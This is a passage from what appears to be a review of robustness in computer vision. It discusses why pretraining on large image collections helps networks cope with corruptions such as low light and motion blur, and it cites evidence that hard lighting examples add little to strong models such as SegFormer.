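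Mintun and colleagues' distance is one way to explain why pretraining helps against so many corruptions. A collection of millions of photographs contains some that are dark, blurred, noisy or partly hidden, so most corruptions have a close match somewhere in it. On this account, pretraining helps because it leaves fewer corruptions unfamiliar, not because it makes networks good at handling unfamiliar ones. A rare effect, such as flashing emergency lights in a dirty lens, could still be missing from the collection.

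Pretraining also leaves weaknesses. Richards's test of CLIP on road hazards showed them in both low light and motion blur. An engineer can combine the two approaches, and the 3D effects lowered the error of a network already trained on Omnidata.

It is unknown whether hard examples of lighting would improve a broadly trained network, but the limited evidence suggests they may add little. Shen and colleagues found smaller gains with ResNet-152, which was already a strong steering network, than with shallower networks. On clean Cityscapes images, Zheng and colleagues improved on the standard recipe by 2.0 points with PSPNet, an older network, but by only 0.03 points with SegFormer, a more robust transformer.
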